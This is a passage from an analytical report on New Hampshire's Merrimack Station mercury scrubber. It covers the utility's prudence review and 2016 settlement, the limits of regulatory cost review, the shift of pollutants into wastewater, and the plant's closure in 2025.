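PSNH also argued that selling the plant was not practical. It said a sale would have taken up to two years, and any buyer would have wanted protection against the 2013 deadline on terms that would have cost more than the scrubber. Cheap gas from hydraulic fracturing had made coal plants hard to sell, and PSNH thought it might have had to pay someone to take Merrimack.

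This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the scrubber was a good investment. If buyers in 2009 thought that gas prices had made coal uneconomic, PSNH had reason to ask whether the same prices had made the scrubber uneconomic too. The company replied that nobody could yet know where gas prices would settle. That may excuse a wrong guess, but when a $457 million project depends on gas prices, uncertainty about them is a good reason to redo the calculation. The difficulty of selling the plant is also not an argument against closing it.

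### What the parties asked for

The commission held seven days of hearings in October 2014. Its staff had audited the project and put the total at $415.5 million after a small adjustment. Evans-Brown (2014), reporting for New Hampshire Public Radio, wrote that the main issue was whether PSNH had been prudent to build the project once it knew the cost would be much higher. The parties' positions differed by hundreds of millions of dollars.

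| Party | Position | Cost to the company's owners | Share of $415.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNH | Full recovery | None | 0 percent |
| Commission staff | Full recovery | None | 0 percent |
| CLF | Recovery of at most $128 million | At least $287.5 million | At least 69 percent |
| Consumer Advocate, on spending after March 2009 | Disallow $290 million to $365 million | $290 million to $365 million | 70 to 88 percent |
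| Consumer Advocate, on a penalty for imprudence | Disallow at least 25 percent | At least about $105 million | At least 25 percent |

PSNH argued that it had obeyed the law and managed the work well. It conceded that 2009 would have been the time to consider retiring the plant, but said it had taken the failure of that year's two bills as a signal to continue. The staff agreed that the company's decisions were reasonable given the law and the information available. Jacobs Consultancy, which the staff had hired in January 2010 to monitor construction, concluded that PSNH had managed the project responsibly. But the staff said the commission could still impose a remedy if it found that PSNH had given it incomplete information.

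CLF's figure came from the cancellation study. If PSNH should have stopped in March 2009, customers owed it only the $128 million it could no longer avoid. The Consumer Advocate used the same month and reached a similar figure at the low end of its range. Its 25 percent penalty rested on a different theory, that the company should lose part of its money for behaving badly, and did not require calculating what an earlier stop would have saved. The penalty looks like an alternative to the larger disallowance, because the two together would exceed the whole cost of the scrubber.

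The Consumer Advocate also objected to the early finish. Because the scrubber was completed in 2011, its costs began to build up sooner, so the Consumer Advocate wanted PSNH to recalculate the deferred balance as if those costs had started building up in July 2013. TransCanada asked for less than full recovery and suggested a lower rate of return. The Sierra Club argued that PSNH should have looked for cheaper ways to control mercury. In a footnote, the commission dismissed that argument because the law had specified the technology.

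### The settlement

The parties filed their closing briefs in November 2014, and a ruling should have followed. But the legislature had become interested in selling PSNH's power plants, and on December 26 the company asked the commission to pause while it sought an agreement with legislators and the other parties. In January the commission paused the scrubber case but not a parallel case about the sale. The commission wanted monthly updates and would continue the pause only while the talks made progress (Evans-Brown, 2015). State Senator Jeb Bradley planned to act as a go-between for the groups.

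In June 2015, PSNH, which began using the name Eversource that year, filed a settlement. It agreed to sell its power plants and to give up $25 million of the return its shareholders had accumulated on the scrubber. In exchange, it could recover the rest of the scrubber's cost. After the sale, bonds would finance whatever was still unpaid, and customers would repay the bonds through their bills.

CLF, TransCanada and the Consumer Advocate all signed the agreement, although two of them had asked the commission to disallow most of the scrubber's cost. The wider deal helps explain why. Citizens Count's *Eversource approved to sell plants* gives the commission's estimate that the agreement would save customers about $165 million over its first five years, mostly by replacing a return of around 10 percent with financing at about 3 percent. The environmental groups also wanted PSNH to give up its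 coal plants. We therefore can't infer much from the $25 million about what the parties thought their case against the scrubber was worth.

In an unusual arrangement, the commission's general counsel and the director of its electric division became advocates for the settlement because they had taken part in the negotiations, while a separate group of staff advised the commissioners. Terry Cronin, a customer who joined the scrubber case after the hearings, opposed the settlement and asked for a ruling that the scrubber had been imprudent.

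### Order 25,920

The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission approved the settlement on July 1, 2016, and made detailed findings on the scrubber. Commissions usually see a settlement before they hear the evidence, but this one had already heard seven days of testimony, so it could compare the agreement with the ruling it might have made.

The commission found the investment prudent because the law required the scrubber and PSNH's decision to keep the plant was "within the bounds of reasonableness". It noted that the competing experts had used the same type of analysis and reached different results, but it did not say which assumptions about gas prices it found more convincing, and the range-of-reasonableness test did not require it to. It also agreed with Jacobs that PSNH had managed construction prudently, which no party had challenged, and accepted the audited cost of $415.5 million.

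The commission was much harsher about PSNH's conduct. It held that, regardless of the 2006 law, a utility must keep updating its evaluation of alternatives during a large project. PSNH's corporate manual showed that the company understood this duty. PSNH had risked "an imprudent investment of significant magnitude" by not updating its analysis in 2009, and the commission called this failure contrary to good utility management.

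The commission also found that PSNH had not been candid. When the commission opened its inquiry into the $457 million estimate in 2008, PSNH did not disclose that the scrubber's economics depended on a wide gap between gas and coal prices. The commission said it was "very concerned" and reminded utilities to present all relevant information, good or bad. Opponents had accused PSNH of being no more candid with the legislature in 2009, but the commission made no separate finding on that.

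The regulator concluded that it could have penalized the company for both failures and that a $25 million disallowance, about 6 percent of the audited cost, would have been reasonable. PSNH gave up profit but none of the capital it had spent, so its owners lost less than they would have from an ordinary $25 million disallowance. NH Business Review's *Transparency and the Eversource settlement* counted most of the scrubber's cost among the "stranded costs" that customers would keep paying.

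### Whether the findings fit together

The commission found that PSNH had invested prudently, even though it had failed to do what good management required, because the failure had made no difference. The commission relied on PSNH's later study, which showed that an analysis in 2009 "would have forecast customer benefits". On this view, a manager who skips a calculation but makes a choice that it would have supported has behaved badly without wasting any money, so customers have no loss to recover.

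This approach is defensible in general, because a commission that disallowed every investment with a gap in its paperwork would punish companies for harmless mistakes. In this case, however, the evidence did not fully support the conclusion. Earlier in the same order, the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission had described NERA's results as favorable under some assumptions and unfavorable under others. Those results may show that a reasonable manager could have continued, but they do not show what forecast PSNH would have obtained in 2009, or that its managers would have continued if they had seen an unfavorable one.

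The commission also cited precedents that gave more weight to a missing analysis. A 2012 Oregon decision disallowed part of an investment because the utility had not reasonably examined alternatives, and in a 1991 case the commission itself refused recovery of expenses in similar circumstances. It could have followed these decisions and disallowed a sum for the failure itself. Instead it approved the $25 million that the parties had negotiated, without explaining why that figure was better than $10 million or the Consumer Advocate's $105 million.

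Treating a missing analysis this leniently gives a company in PSNH's position a financial incentive not to update its own. If an update shows losses, it becomes the best evidence for the company's opponents, who may ask the commission to disallow everything spent afterwards. If the company never does the update, it can hire an expert years later to show that continuing was within the range of reasonable choices. In this case, an update might have put nearly $300 million at risk, while going without one ended in a $25 million concession. PSNH may not have reasoned this way, and the manual suggests that its parent company wanted updates.

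The test of harm also leaves out the legislature. The commission acknowledged that an updated analysis would have informed the 2009 legislative debate. Lawmakers knew the new price, but the record does not show that PSNH told them how wide the gap between gas and coal prices had to be. The company then cited their decision not to change the law as a reason for continuing. NERA's study could help the commission judge whether PSNH's managers acted reasonably, but it could not show how legislators would have voted with the missing information.

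## How well cost review finds overruns

Whether the Merrimack scrubber ran over budget depends on which earlier price the reviewer compares its cost with. The audited cost of $415.5 million is well above the price legislators had in mind in 2006 but somewhat below the price PSNH announced in 2008.

| Baseline | Amount | Audited cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual estimate given to legislators | $250 million | 66 percent higher |
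| Site-specific budget of 2008 | $457 million | 9 percent lower |

News reports compared the scrubber's final cost with two different starting figures. Evans-Brown, in *'Scrubber' Cost Dispute Heard By Regulator*, told radio listeners that a $250 million scrubber had ended up costing $422 million. Power Magazine called $457 million the project's "initial budget" and quoted a member of the project team who said that the cost never increased and the work came in 7.6 percent under budget. Since 7.6 percent below $457 million is about $422 million, the two accounts agree on what PSNH spent.

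A prudence reviewer will normally use the later figure, because a manager signing contracts in 2009 had a budget for this particular plant. According to Power Magazine, URS, the engineering firm managing the project, had sent preliminary specifications to the main bidders, asked for technical comments and prices, and then drawn up a budget for one scrubber serving both of Merrimack's coal units. The earlier figure was not specific to the site or a legal cap.

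That is a fair way to judge managers, but it leaves out the earlier increase in the estimate. The estimate rose by $207 million before construction began, and spending was then $41.5 million below the new figure. The increase mattered to the argument that PSNH should have closed the plant, but nobody had to justify it as an overrun. Spending less than the 2008 budget is also weak evidence of thrift, because the company and its contractor wrote that budget. Bidders' prices constrained it somewhat, but the bidders knew the deadline and may have charged more because of it.

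### What the consultants and the auditors checked

Staff at the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission did not bring in Jacobs Consultancy until January 2010, seventeen months after PSNH disclosed the higher estimate. Jacobs reviewed the work already done and then monitored the rest, producing an initial report, three quarterly reports in 2011 and a final report in September 2012. According to the commission's final order, Jacobs approved of how PSNH planned its contracts, chose and approved suppliers, analyzed risks, and controlled cost and schedule.

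Jacobs also explained why the two estimates differed. The first had left out a guarantee of mercury removal, the owner's costs (what a company spends on a project itself, beyond what it pays the main contractors) and the special needs of the Merrimack site. Inflation also raised the cost. PSNH gave much the same explanation. A report it commissioned in 2008 attributed the increase to the unusual design, which had to catch mercury as well as other pollutants, and the difficulty of fitting it into the existing plant. According to Evans-Brown, PSNH's lead attorney, Bob Bersak, told the commission in 2014 that commodity prices and "engineering complexity" had pushed the cost beyond what many people expected.

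The explanation is believable. It shows that the $457 million bought a more complete product than the $250 million would have, but not that either was a good price. The omissions were significant, since removing mercury was the point of the law. An engineer can have good reasons to leave such things out of an early estimate, but a company that wants a project approved can also welcome the omission, and a reconciliation looks the same in both cases.

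Jacobs attached a disclaimer that it had relied on information from others without verifying it. Consultants often do this, and it doesn't mean the information was wrong. It does limit what a favorable report can establish, because Jacobs was less able to discover anything missing from PSNH's documents than to judge whether the process they described was sound.

The commission's Audit Division let PSNH comment on its drafts and calculated a total cost of $417,526,603. It then recommended removing $2,014,714 for a building on the site that was not part of the scrubber project, which left $415,511,889. PSNH agreed, and nobody objected to the final figure.

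The correction came to about half of one percent. It may not have saved customers anything, because PSNH could seek to recover the building's cost in the same way as the cost of other general plant at Merrimack. An auditor who matches invoices to accounts can establish that the company spent the money and booked it in the right place, but not whether a tougher negotiator would have spent less.

PSNH wanted the commission to ask only whether it had spent the money properly. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that the company had tried to take this argument to the state's supreme court, without success. If it had succeeded, the review would have covered roughly what Jacobs and the auditors did, and on their evidence the owners would have lost nothing. The commission based its acceptance of a $25 million concession on the wider questions of whether PSNH had kept its economic analysis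 up to date and told the commission what it knew.

### Which overruns get through

Reviewers need something to compare a cost with. They have a decent chance of finding an overrun when the company's own rules or a rival bid provide that comparison, but much less chance when the extra cost came from outside the company or from someone else's decision.

| Cause of the extra cost | What a reviewer can compare it with | Usual result |
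|---|---|---|
| An item booked to the wrong project | Invoices and accounting rules | The auditor moves it |
| Weak procurement | Rival bids and the company's purchasing rules | A disallowance is possible |
| Poor control of the work | Schedules, contract changes and repair records | A disallowance is possible |
| A low estimate at enactment | The finished design | Customers pay |
| Higher market prices | What other buyers paid | Customers pay |
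| Added scope | The reason for adding it | Customers pay if the reason was sound at the time |

Market prices were a problem in these years. An exhibit held by the New Mexico Environment Department (2018) quotes another utility, PEF, on what happened after the federal Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005. Power companies all sought pollution controls at once, when a growing economy was already keeping builders busy. Hurricane Katrina added to the demand for construction, and China and India were buying steel and concrete. PEF reported significant cost increases across the industry, especially for scrubbers and one type of equipment that removes nitrogen oxides.

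No manager at PSNH could have prevented those cost increases, so regulators are right to allow them in a prudence review. But regulation caused some of them. When a rule makes many companies buy from the same few suppliers by the same date, the price rises for all of them, and a reviewer who compares one company's price with another's will find it normal.

Added scope passes review because the reviewer judges the decision as of the day it was made. PSNH built a truck wash at Merrimack when it was trucking Venezuelan coal there from Portsmouth. It planned to send the trucks back loaded with gypsum, a salable by-product of the scrubber, and coal dust would have spoiled the gypsum. The truck deliveries of coal stopped in April 2012. The Consumer Advocate argued that PSNH should earn no return on a truck wash nobody was using.

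The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission found the truck wash prudent, which no party had contested, and also "used and useful". It admitted that the evidence could support finding the wash not used and useful, but said it might help PSNH buy coal from other markets. This was generous, because New Hampshire lets a utility recover the cost of a prudent asset that has fallen out of use, and the commission could have allowed that while denying PSNH a return.

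The regulator also rejected the argument that customers should pay a return on only part of the scrubber because Merrimack was running at 40 percent of capacity. It said that state law has no category of "partially" useful equipment and that inventing one could unsettle investors and raise borrowing costs. It also approved the cost of the wastewater plant that PSNH added after 2008. The $457 million budget did not include that $36.4 million plant, so if the audited total does include it, the project's original parts came in about 17 percent under budget.

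The low estimate at enactment is the most serious entry in the table, because legislators use the estimate to decide whether to have a mandate at all. One scrubber does not show that such estimates are usually too low, however. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of about half of them and underestimated only a few. Costs were lower than predicted because companies found cheaper ways to comply than regulators had foreseen, and because some rules cut less pollution than planned.

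Large construction projects, by contrast, tend to cost more than estimated. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels and found that costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine cases out of ten, by 28 percent on average. A mandate for one device at one plant resembles these projects more than it resembles an industry-wide rule, because the work happens at a single site with its own difficulties and the company is not allowed to switch to a cheaper method invented in the meantime. So the reassuring result for regulations in general probably does not apply to a statute like New Hampshire's, although neither study tested that kind of law.

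### When an unnecessary dollar pays

A utility earns its profit on capital, so it may not mind an expensive project. Whether it would profit from spending an unnecessary dollar depends on its return and the chance that a reviewer catches it. A small model makes this trade-off explicit.

Let x be the amount by which the authorized return exceeds what investors really require, as a share of capital per year. Let A be the years factor, which converts that yearly excess into a single sum at the start, allowing for the fact that the outstanding balance shrinks. Let q be the expected share of unnecessary spending that the commission disallows. If the dollar survives review, the company gets it back with the normal return, plus an excess worth xA. If the commission disallows it, the company loses the dollar. Padding therefore pays when

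(1 − q)xA > q, or equivalently q < xA / (1 + xA).

Suppose x is 2 percent and A is 10. Then each padded dollar the commission misses earns the company 20 cents on top of its costs, and padding is profitable as long as q is below 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent. A commission that catches one padded dollar in five would make padding unprofitable.

The figure of 10 for A is on the high side. If a company writes off an asset evenly over twenty years, the yearly balances add up to 10.5 times the original cost before discounting. Discounting them at 8.3 percent, the return in the earlier hypothetical example of a $100 million scrubber, lowers A to about 6.3.

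| Excess return, x | Padding pays if q is below (A = 6.3) | Padding pays if q is below (A = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1 percent | 6 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 percent | 11 percent | 17 percent |
| 3 percent | 16 percent | 23 percent |

The excess return matters as much as how well the commission checks costs. If the commission set the return at exactly what investors require, the company would gain nothing from padding its costs, even if no one checked them. An excess of 2 percentage points is also fairly large. Utilities borrow part of their capital at a known interest rate, so the whole excess goes to shareholders. If shareholders supply half the capital, an overall excess of 2 percentage points allows them a return 4 percentage points higher than they require.

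The model assumes that the company cares only about expected profit, can raise the money, and starts earning its return at once. It also assumes that the commission takes back only the padded dollar. If the commission added a penalty of another dollar, padding at x = 2 percent and A = 10 would be profitable only while q was below about 9 percent. The model leaves out the company's reputation with its regulator, which has some value because the two meet again in every rate case.

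Most importantly, it assumes that padding is deliberate. Most waste is probably more mundane. A manager accepts the second quote without asking for a third, or pays for a design margin the plant does not need. Finding savings takes effort, and a company has little reason to make that effort if customers will repay the cost anyway. So a company might tolerate waste even where q is high enough to make deliberate padding unprofitable.

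The scrubber case can't be used to estimate q, the share of *unnecessary* spending that a commission disallows. The company gave up about 6 percent of the audited cost, but that figure is a negotiated concession as a share of all spending. The basic difficulty in measuring how well cost review works is that the amount of waste is unknown. The record is consistent with PSNH having wasted nothing on construction, in which case a perfect reviewer would also have disallowed nothing for waste, and with it having wasted $100 million that Jacobs and the auditors missed entirely.

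### What economists have found

The idea that regulated companies favor capital goes back to Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*. Their model has a monopoly that chooses how much capital and labor to use, while a regulator caps its return on capital at a rate s, somewhat above the true cost of capital r. An unregulated firm that wants to produce cheaply adjusts the mix until the marginal product of capital, divided by that of labor, equals r/w, where w is the wage. The regulated firm stops at a different point:

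marginal product of capital / marginal product of labor = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (s − r)/w.

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the cap constrains the firm. The second term makes capital seem cheaper to the firm than it is, because each extra dollar of capital raises the profit the regulator allows. The firm therefore uses too much capital for the output it produces. The gap s − r is x in the padding model, and the distortion disappears when this gap is zero.

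The firm in Averch and Johnson's model buys too much equipment, but the equipment does useful work. Westfield's *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965) extended the analysis to overpriced equipment and showed that a utility regulated in this way can gain when its suppliers charge it more. Neither paper gave the regulator any power to inspect purchases, so q is zero in both.

*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) adds auditing to the model. The regulator does not know what the firm's costs will be, so it asks the firm to report them. It commits in advance to a policy of prices, audits and penalties, and can check the actual cost afterwards. The best policy is to audit firms that report high costs and penalize those whose actual costs turn out to be low. The threat of a penalty reduces what a firm can gain by exaggerating its costs.

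This kind of audit catches a firm that says a job will cost $100 and does it for $80, but not one that really spends $100 on a job that should cost $80, since the audit confirms that the firm spent $100. Cost review of a scrubber mainly faces the second problem. PSNH's auditors could be almost certain that it had spent $415.5 million without knowing what the job should have cost.

The most relevant evidence on how utilities behave compares power plants whose costs a commission reviews with plants that sell into a competitive market, where owners bear the cost of their own mistakes. Many U.S. states moved plants from the first system to the second around 2000, while others did not. Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, used this split to study coal plants in an emissions trading program for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United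 States. Plant operators could install expensive equipment that removed most of the pollution, make cheaper changes to how the plant burned coal, or buy permits. Fowlie estimated how operators weighed capital costs against running costs, and found that those in deregulated markets were less likely to choose the capital-heavy options than operators of regulated or publicly owned plants.

Cicala (2015), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared power plants that left cost regulation with similar plants that stayed in it, before and after the change. The plants that left tended to cut sulfur in less capital-intensive ways, which in practice means buying low-sulfur coal rather than installing a scrubber. They also paid about 12 percent less for coal relative to the matched plants, but the price they paid for gas did not change.

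The most useful finding here is that regulated plants overpaid for coal but not for gas. A utility earns no return on fuel, so a preference for capital spending cannot explain the overpayment. Cicala's explanation is that commissions can judge gas prices more easily. Gas is a uniform product with a public market price, so a commission can see at once if a utility has paid too much. Coal varies by mine and contract, so it is harder to tell what a given shipment should have cost. A scrubber built to fit two old boilers on one riverbank is even harder to compare with a market price. If commissions missed a 12 percent overpayment on coal, which utilities buy every year, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a machine they will review only once.

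Neither study measured padding or compared strict commissions with lax ones. They show what happens when a company has a choice. A mandate that names the technology leaves it less choice, so its preference for capital can affect only how elaborate the device is or which device the legislature names. A utility earns a return on a scrubber for decades, while much of the expense of carbon injection is the carbon itself, on which it earns no return. Any utility therefore has a reason to prefer a law that names the scrubber, although this isn't evidence that PSNH lobbied for such a law for that reason.

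A stricter commission might deter utilities from investing. Lyon and Mayo (2005) examined this in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, using the 1980s, when state commissions disallowed billions of dollars that utilities had spent, much of it on nuclear plants. If commissions were taking advantage of companies that had already sunk their money, other utilities in the same state should have cut back too. The utilities that suffered disallowances did invest less afterwards, but others in their state generally did not. Lyon and Mayo read this as a sign that investors saw the disallowances as punishment for bad management. A commission can apparently be strict without deterring other utilities, at least if outsiders can see what the penalized company did wrong.

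### Watching an overrun happen at Vogtle

Jacobs arrived at Merrimack after PSNH had settled the design and the budget. Georgia started its review earlier when Georgia Power and its partners built two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. The state's Public Service Commission approved the project in 2009 and then reviewed it every six months. Its staff and an independent construction monitor followed the work, questioned the company's witnesses and testified in public.

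The owners had expected to finish the reactors in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion, but the monitors warned repeatedly that Georgia Power's dates were unrealistic. In 2017 Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and was responsible for building them, went bankrupt. The commission's staff and their experts testified that year that finishing the plant was no longer economic on the terms Georgia Power proposed. In December the commissioners voted unanimously to continue the project, but with a lower return for the company.

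The monitors could report a problem, but only the commissioners could stop the project, and they had reasons not to. Customers had been paying the project's financing costs since 2011 under a 2009 state law, and stopping would have left them with nothing in return. As at Merrimack in 2009, only the money still to be spent counted. That tends to favor finishing, but here the staff's analysis did not favor it, and the project continued anyway.

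The second reactor entered service in April 2024, by which time the total cost had passed $30 billion. In December 2023, the commission had decided that Georgia Power could charge customers $7.56 billion of its construction costs and that its owners would absorb more than $2 billion. That loss was far larger than PSNH's, and years of testimony from monitors had put the staff in a strong position to negotiate it. But customers still paid for most of the overrun, even though reviewers had been on site from the start and the commission, unlike New Hampshire's, had the authority to stop the project.

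## What happens to evidence that the measure is inadequate

A company can build a safety measure on time and under budget and still end up with an inadequate one. This can happen in four ways:

- The measure misses its target. A scrubber that caught half the mercury would fail a law that required 80 percent.
- The measure moves the harm elsewhere, for example from the air into a river.
- A better method overtakes it, so that the same money would now buy more protection.
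- The measure protects something no longer worth running, and has little left to do.

At Merrimack, the scrubber easily met its mercury target. But it moved pollutants from the air into water, and the plant was soon running only rarely. Nobody settled whether a better method existed, because the commission dismissed the Sierra Club's argument on that point without weighing it.

### The scrubber's performance

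The first results were good. *TOP PLANT* (Neville, 2012), an article in Power Magazine, reported that the scrubber was removing 97 to 98 percent of the mercury and about the same share of the sulfur dioxide. *PSNH* (Nadolny, April 2012) put mercury removal at about 98 percent, based on tests by an outside firm that PSNH had hired. EPA's *Flue Gas Desulfurization Wastewater* (2020), a response to public comments on the plant's water permit, cites a later PSNH figure of about 95 percent.

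All these numbers come from the company or a contractor it paid. They also rest on occasional tests, because PSNH could monitor sulfur dioxide continuously but, according to its spokesman, had no similar technology for mercury. Still, the tests would have had to be badly wrong for the scrubber to miss its target of an 80 percent cut. That target allows 20 percent of the mercury through, while a scrubber that removes 95 to 98 percent lets through only 2 to 5 percent.

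Merrimack Station failed a different test eleven years later. On February 27, 2023, its emissions of particulate matter, or soot, exceeded a federal limit, although its hydrogen chloride emissions stayed within theirs, according to the New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services' *Stack Test Summary Report* (2023). Vermont Public's *Merrimack Station faces scrutiny from regulators* (2024) gives the soot rate as 0.052 pounds per million British thermal units, which was about 70 percent above the limit, according to NHPR's *Delays in emissions testing at New England's last running coal plant* (2023). The owner blamed a broken tray inside the scrubber and replaced it. Inside Climate News' *New England Says Goodbye to Coal as Merrimack Station Powers Down* also mentions elevated mercury but gives no figure.

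The state found that the plant ran out of compliance for 114 hours after the test. The failed test was the first in records going back to 2000, according to New Hampshire Public Radio, so it looks more like a maintenance problem than a flaw in the technology. But the plant tested these emissions only once every three years, and a valid test required it to run at at least 90 percent of its maximum output. The owner tried several times to run a new test without completing one. In February 2024 the state's environmental commissioner ordered it to complete one by March 23, according to the Concord Monitor's *State gives hard pollution deadline to Bow power plant*.

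### From the air into the water

In a wet scrubber, the flue gas passes through a spray of limestone slurry. The slurry absorbs sulfur dioxide, along with mercury, arsenic, selenium and chlorides. Chlorides would corrode the steel vessel if they built up, so operators regularly drain some of the liquid, which contains the captured pollutants. EPA's *Determination of Technology-Based Effluent Limits for the Flue Gas Desulfurization Wastewater* (2011) describes this as "exchanging air pollution for water pollution". The exchange matters because arsenic, mercury and selenium accumulate in living things. The 2006 law specified a wet system, so complying with it meant producing this wastewater.

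PSNH hired Siemens to design a treatment system that removes metals by chemical precipitation, then passes the water through filters and adsorbent material to catch more of the mercury and arsenic. PSNH told EPA of this plan in May 2009 and applied a year later for the new federal permit it needed to discharge the treated water into the Merrimack River. EPA later complained that PSNH had designed, financed and mostly built the system without first discussing whether it would meet federal standards. The agency conceded that no regulation required such a discussion, but said it did not have to approve the system just because PSNH had already built it.

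On November 8, 2010, EPA told PSNH that it disagreed with the design. The company thought EPA was wrong, but early in 2011 it added the $36.4 million second treatment system, which the 2008 estimate had not included. This system evaporates the water from the first one and crystallizes what is left, producing solid waste and a little liquid. The plant needs no discharge permit if nothing flows into the river.

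The 2006 law made the scrubber deadline contingent on federal permits, and PSNH could have asked the state for more time. But early mercury cuts earned credits, and a delay would have added financing costs. EPA did not issue a final permit until 2020, so waiting could have postponed the mercury cuts for years. Given what PSNH knew at the time, buying the second system looks reasonable.

The purchase changed the standard that PSNH had to meet. EPA's first draft permit, in September 2011, would have allowed PSNH to discharge scrubber wastewater if it added biological treatment to remove selenium. That was less strict than the system PSNH was already adding. After EPA learned that the evaporation equipment had been running since June 2012, it decided that this equipment was the best available technology for the site. Its revised draft, in April 2014, prohibited any discharge of scrubber wastewater.

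PSNH then asked EPA for permission to bypass the second system and discharge from the first. EPA took comments on the revised draft until October 22, 2014, a day before the commission finished its hearings on the scrubber's cost. The company was asking one regulator to let it charge customers for the system and another to let it leave that system idle. PSNH told the commission that it was only trying to "push back" against onerous regulation and gain "operational flexibility".

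PSNH also trucked some of the wastewater to municipal sewage plants. In February 2013, it sent 292,000 gallons that had not gone through the evaporation system to plants in Hooksett and Allenstown. Environmental groups objected that this merely changed where the pollutants entered the water, because sewage plants are not designed to remove toxic metals. The sewage utility in Lowell, Massachusetts, which also took wastewater from Merrimack, replied that each metal was present at less than one part per million and that the utility had complied with its own permit. It cited typical removal rates of 60 percent for mercury and 50 percent for selenium. At those rates, 40 percent of the mercury and half of the selenium would still have reached the Merrimack River.

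The amounts of mercury were probably small. Even at one part per million, the top of Lowell's range, the February shipments would have contained about 2.4 pounds, and PSNH's consultant put the actual concentrations in parts per billion or trillion. Before the law, the state's two coal plants emitted about 120 pounds a year into the air. Lowell and PSNH both wanted the shipments to continue, so their figures deserve some caution, but they would have to be very wrong for the scrubber to have done more environmental harm than good. The clearer loss was the $36.4 million, which the law's supporters had not counted in their 2006 comparison of costs and benefits.

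### How the legal tests treated these facts

Prudence is judged as of the time of the decision, but New Hampshire's supreme court judges usefulness by the asset's value when the commission considers putting it into rates. Facts that emerged after the scrubber was built could therefore affect the result mainly through the used-and-useful test.

The wastewater case shows how firmly the hindsight rule kept later evidence out of the prudence review. Jacobs Consultancy had called the second system a proper decision on the assumption that PSNH would use it permanently. CLF and the Sierra Club asked the New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission to find the system prudent only on the condition that PSNH kept running it. The commission set no such condition, which is a sound reading of prudence, since a request to EPA in 2014 cannot make a 2010 decision careless.

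The Consumer Advocate then argued that the second system was overbuilt and not "used and useful," so PSNH should earn no return on it. The commission rejected this argument because the system was running both when the commission set temporary rates in 2012 and during the hearings. If EPA had granted the bypass a month later, PSNH could have kept earning a return on idle equipment until another rate case.

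The test had even less effect on the rest of the project. The commission accepted the idle truck wash because it might be useful again, and it refused to treat the scrubber as partly useful at 40 percent of capacity, as it had in another PSNH case in April 2014. At the 8.30 percent return in the earlier example, owners would earn about $34.5 million on a $415.5 million scrubber in its first year. Paying them in proportion to the plant's use would have cut that year's return by nearly $21 million, compared with the $25 million that the whole settlement cost them.

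The commission's position has some merit, because a scrubber must be big enough for the plant's full output even if the plant reaches it on only a few days a year. Cutting the return in proportion to use would also have made PSNH's owners pay for a fall in gas prices after the legislature had required the company to build the scrubber. The truck wash ruling is harder to defend, because almost any idle asset might be useful someday.

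The variance clause, the New Hampshire General Court's *125-O:17 Variances* (2006), let the Department of Environmental Services consider new facts, but only when the owner asked for a variance from the mercury requirement. The department could excuse a scrubber that removed too little mercury, but nobody could use the clause to require something better. A scrubber that removes 95 percent of the mercury needs no variance, no matter what it does to the water or how seldom the plant runs.

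### The sale and the closure

Under the settlement, PSNH had to sell its power plants. The commission approved the sale of the fuel-burning ones on November 28, 2017, and in 2018 Merrimack passed to Granite Shore Power, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Merrimack Station*. The new owner did not take on the scrubber's full cost, and PSNH's customers had to pay the rest as a stranded cost.

The New Hampshire Public Utilities Commission's *Order Granting Petition* (2018) let PSNH issue up to $690 million in bonds to cover all the plants it was selling, along with deferred charges and the expenses of the sale, so the scrubber accounted for only part of the total. The last bonds were expected to mature within about 15 years, so if PSNH issued them in 2018, customers could be making payments until about 2033.

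The bonds also changed who paid. Customers could avoid the default rate by switching suppliers, but the bond charge applies to every retail customer on PSNH's wires, including those who had switched before the scrubber ran. The fixed cost no longer fell on a shrinking group, but nobody could avoid the charge by choosing cheaper power.

Inside Climate News reports that the plant operated at 70 to 80 percent of capacity in the early 2000s but never above 8 percent in its last six years. To estimate the effect on the scrubber's value, suppose the $415.5 million is spread evenly over twenty years, or $20.8 million a year, with no return and no running costs. Running continuously, the 438-megawatt plant could generate about 3.84 million megawatt-hours a year.

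| Share of capacity used | Output in a year | Scrubber cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent, as in the early 2000s | 2.88 million megawatt-hours | $7 |
| 40 percent, the figure in the 2014 case | 1.53 million megawatt-hours | $14 |
| 8 percent, the highest of the last six years | 0.31 million megawatt-hours | $68 |

As the plant's output fell, the scrubber caught less mercury because the plant was burning less coal. Citizens Count reported that critics of the 2016 settlement had warned the scrubber could be obsolete within a few years, because coal plants like Merrimack would probably close or switch to gas. They were right that the scrubber would become less useful, though it took longer than they had warned.

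In March 2024, Granite Shore agreed to stop burning coal at Merrimack by 2028, settling a lawsuit by CLF and the Sierra Club, as WBUR's *New England’s last coal plants will close by 2028* (2024) reported. The suit alleged Clean Water Act violations and did not concern the scrubber's prudence. The plant ran on fewer than 30 days that year. It had also lost its capacity funding, the payments a plant receives for standing ready, and would almost certainly have closed within a year or so anyway, according to Granite Geek's *NH had a mixed bag of energy news this year* (2025).

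Granite Shore ended commercial operation on September 12, 2025, for financial reasons, according to the Sierra Club's *Last New England Coal Plant Closes Three Years Ahead of Retirement Date* (2025). The scrubber had run for almost exactly fourteen years. A spokesperson for the regional grid operator told WBUR that the grid did not depend on the plant and that coal had supplied 0.22 percent of the region's power in 2024 (*New England's last coal plant has stopped operating, according to its owners*, 2025). Granite Shore has since asked to study a 350-megawatt grid connection in Bow. The plant is the most likely site for a data center the town has discussed with a company, according to the Concord Monitor's *Bow in talks to become site of new data center* (2026).

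### Why the finding stood

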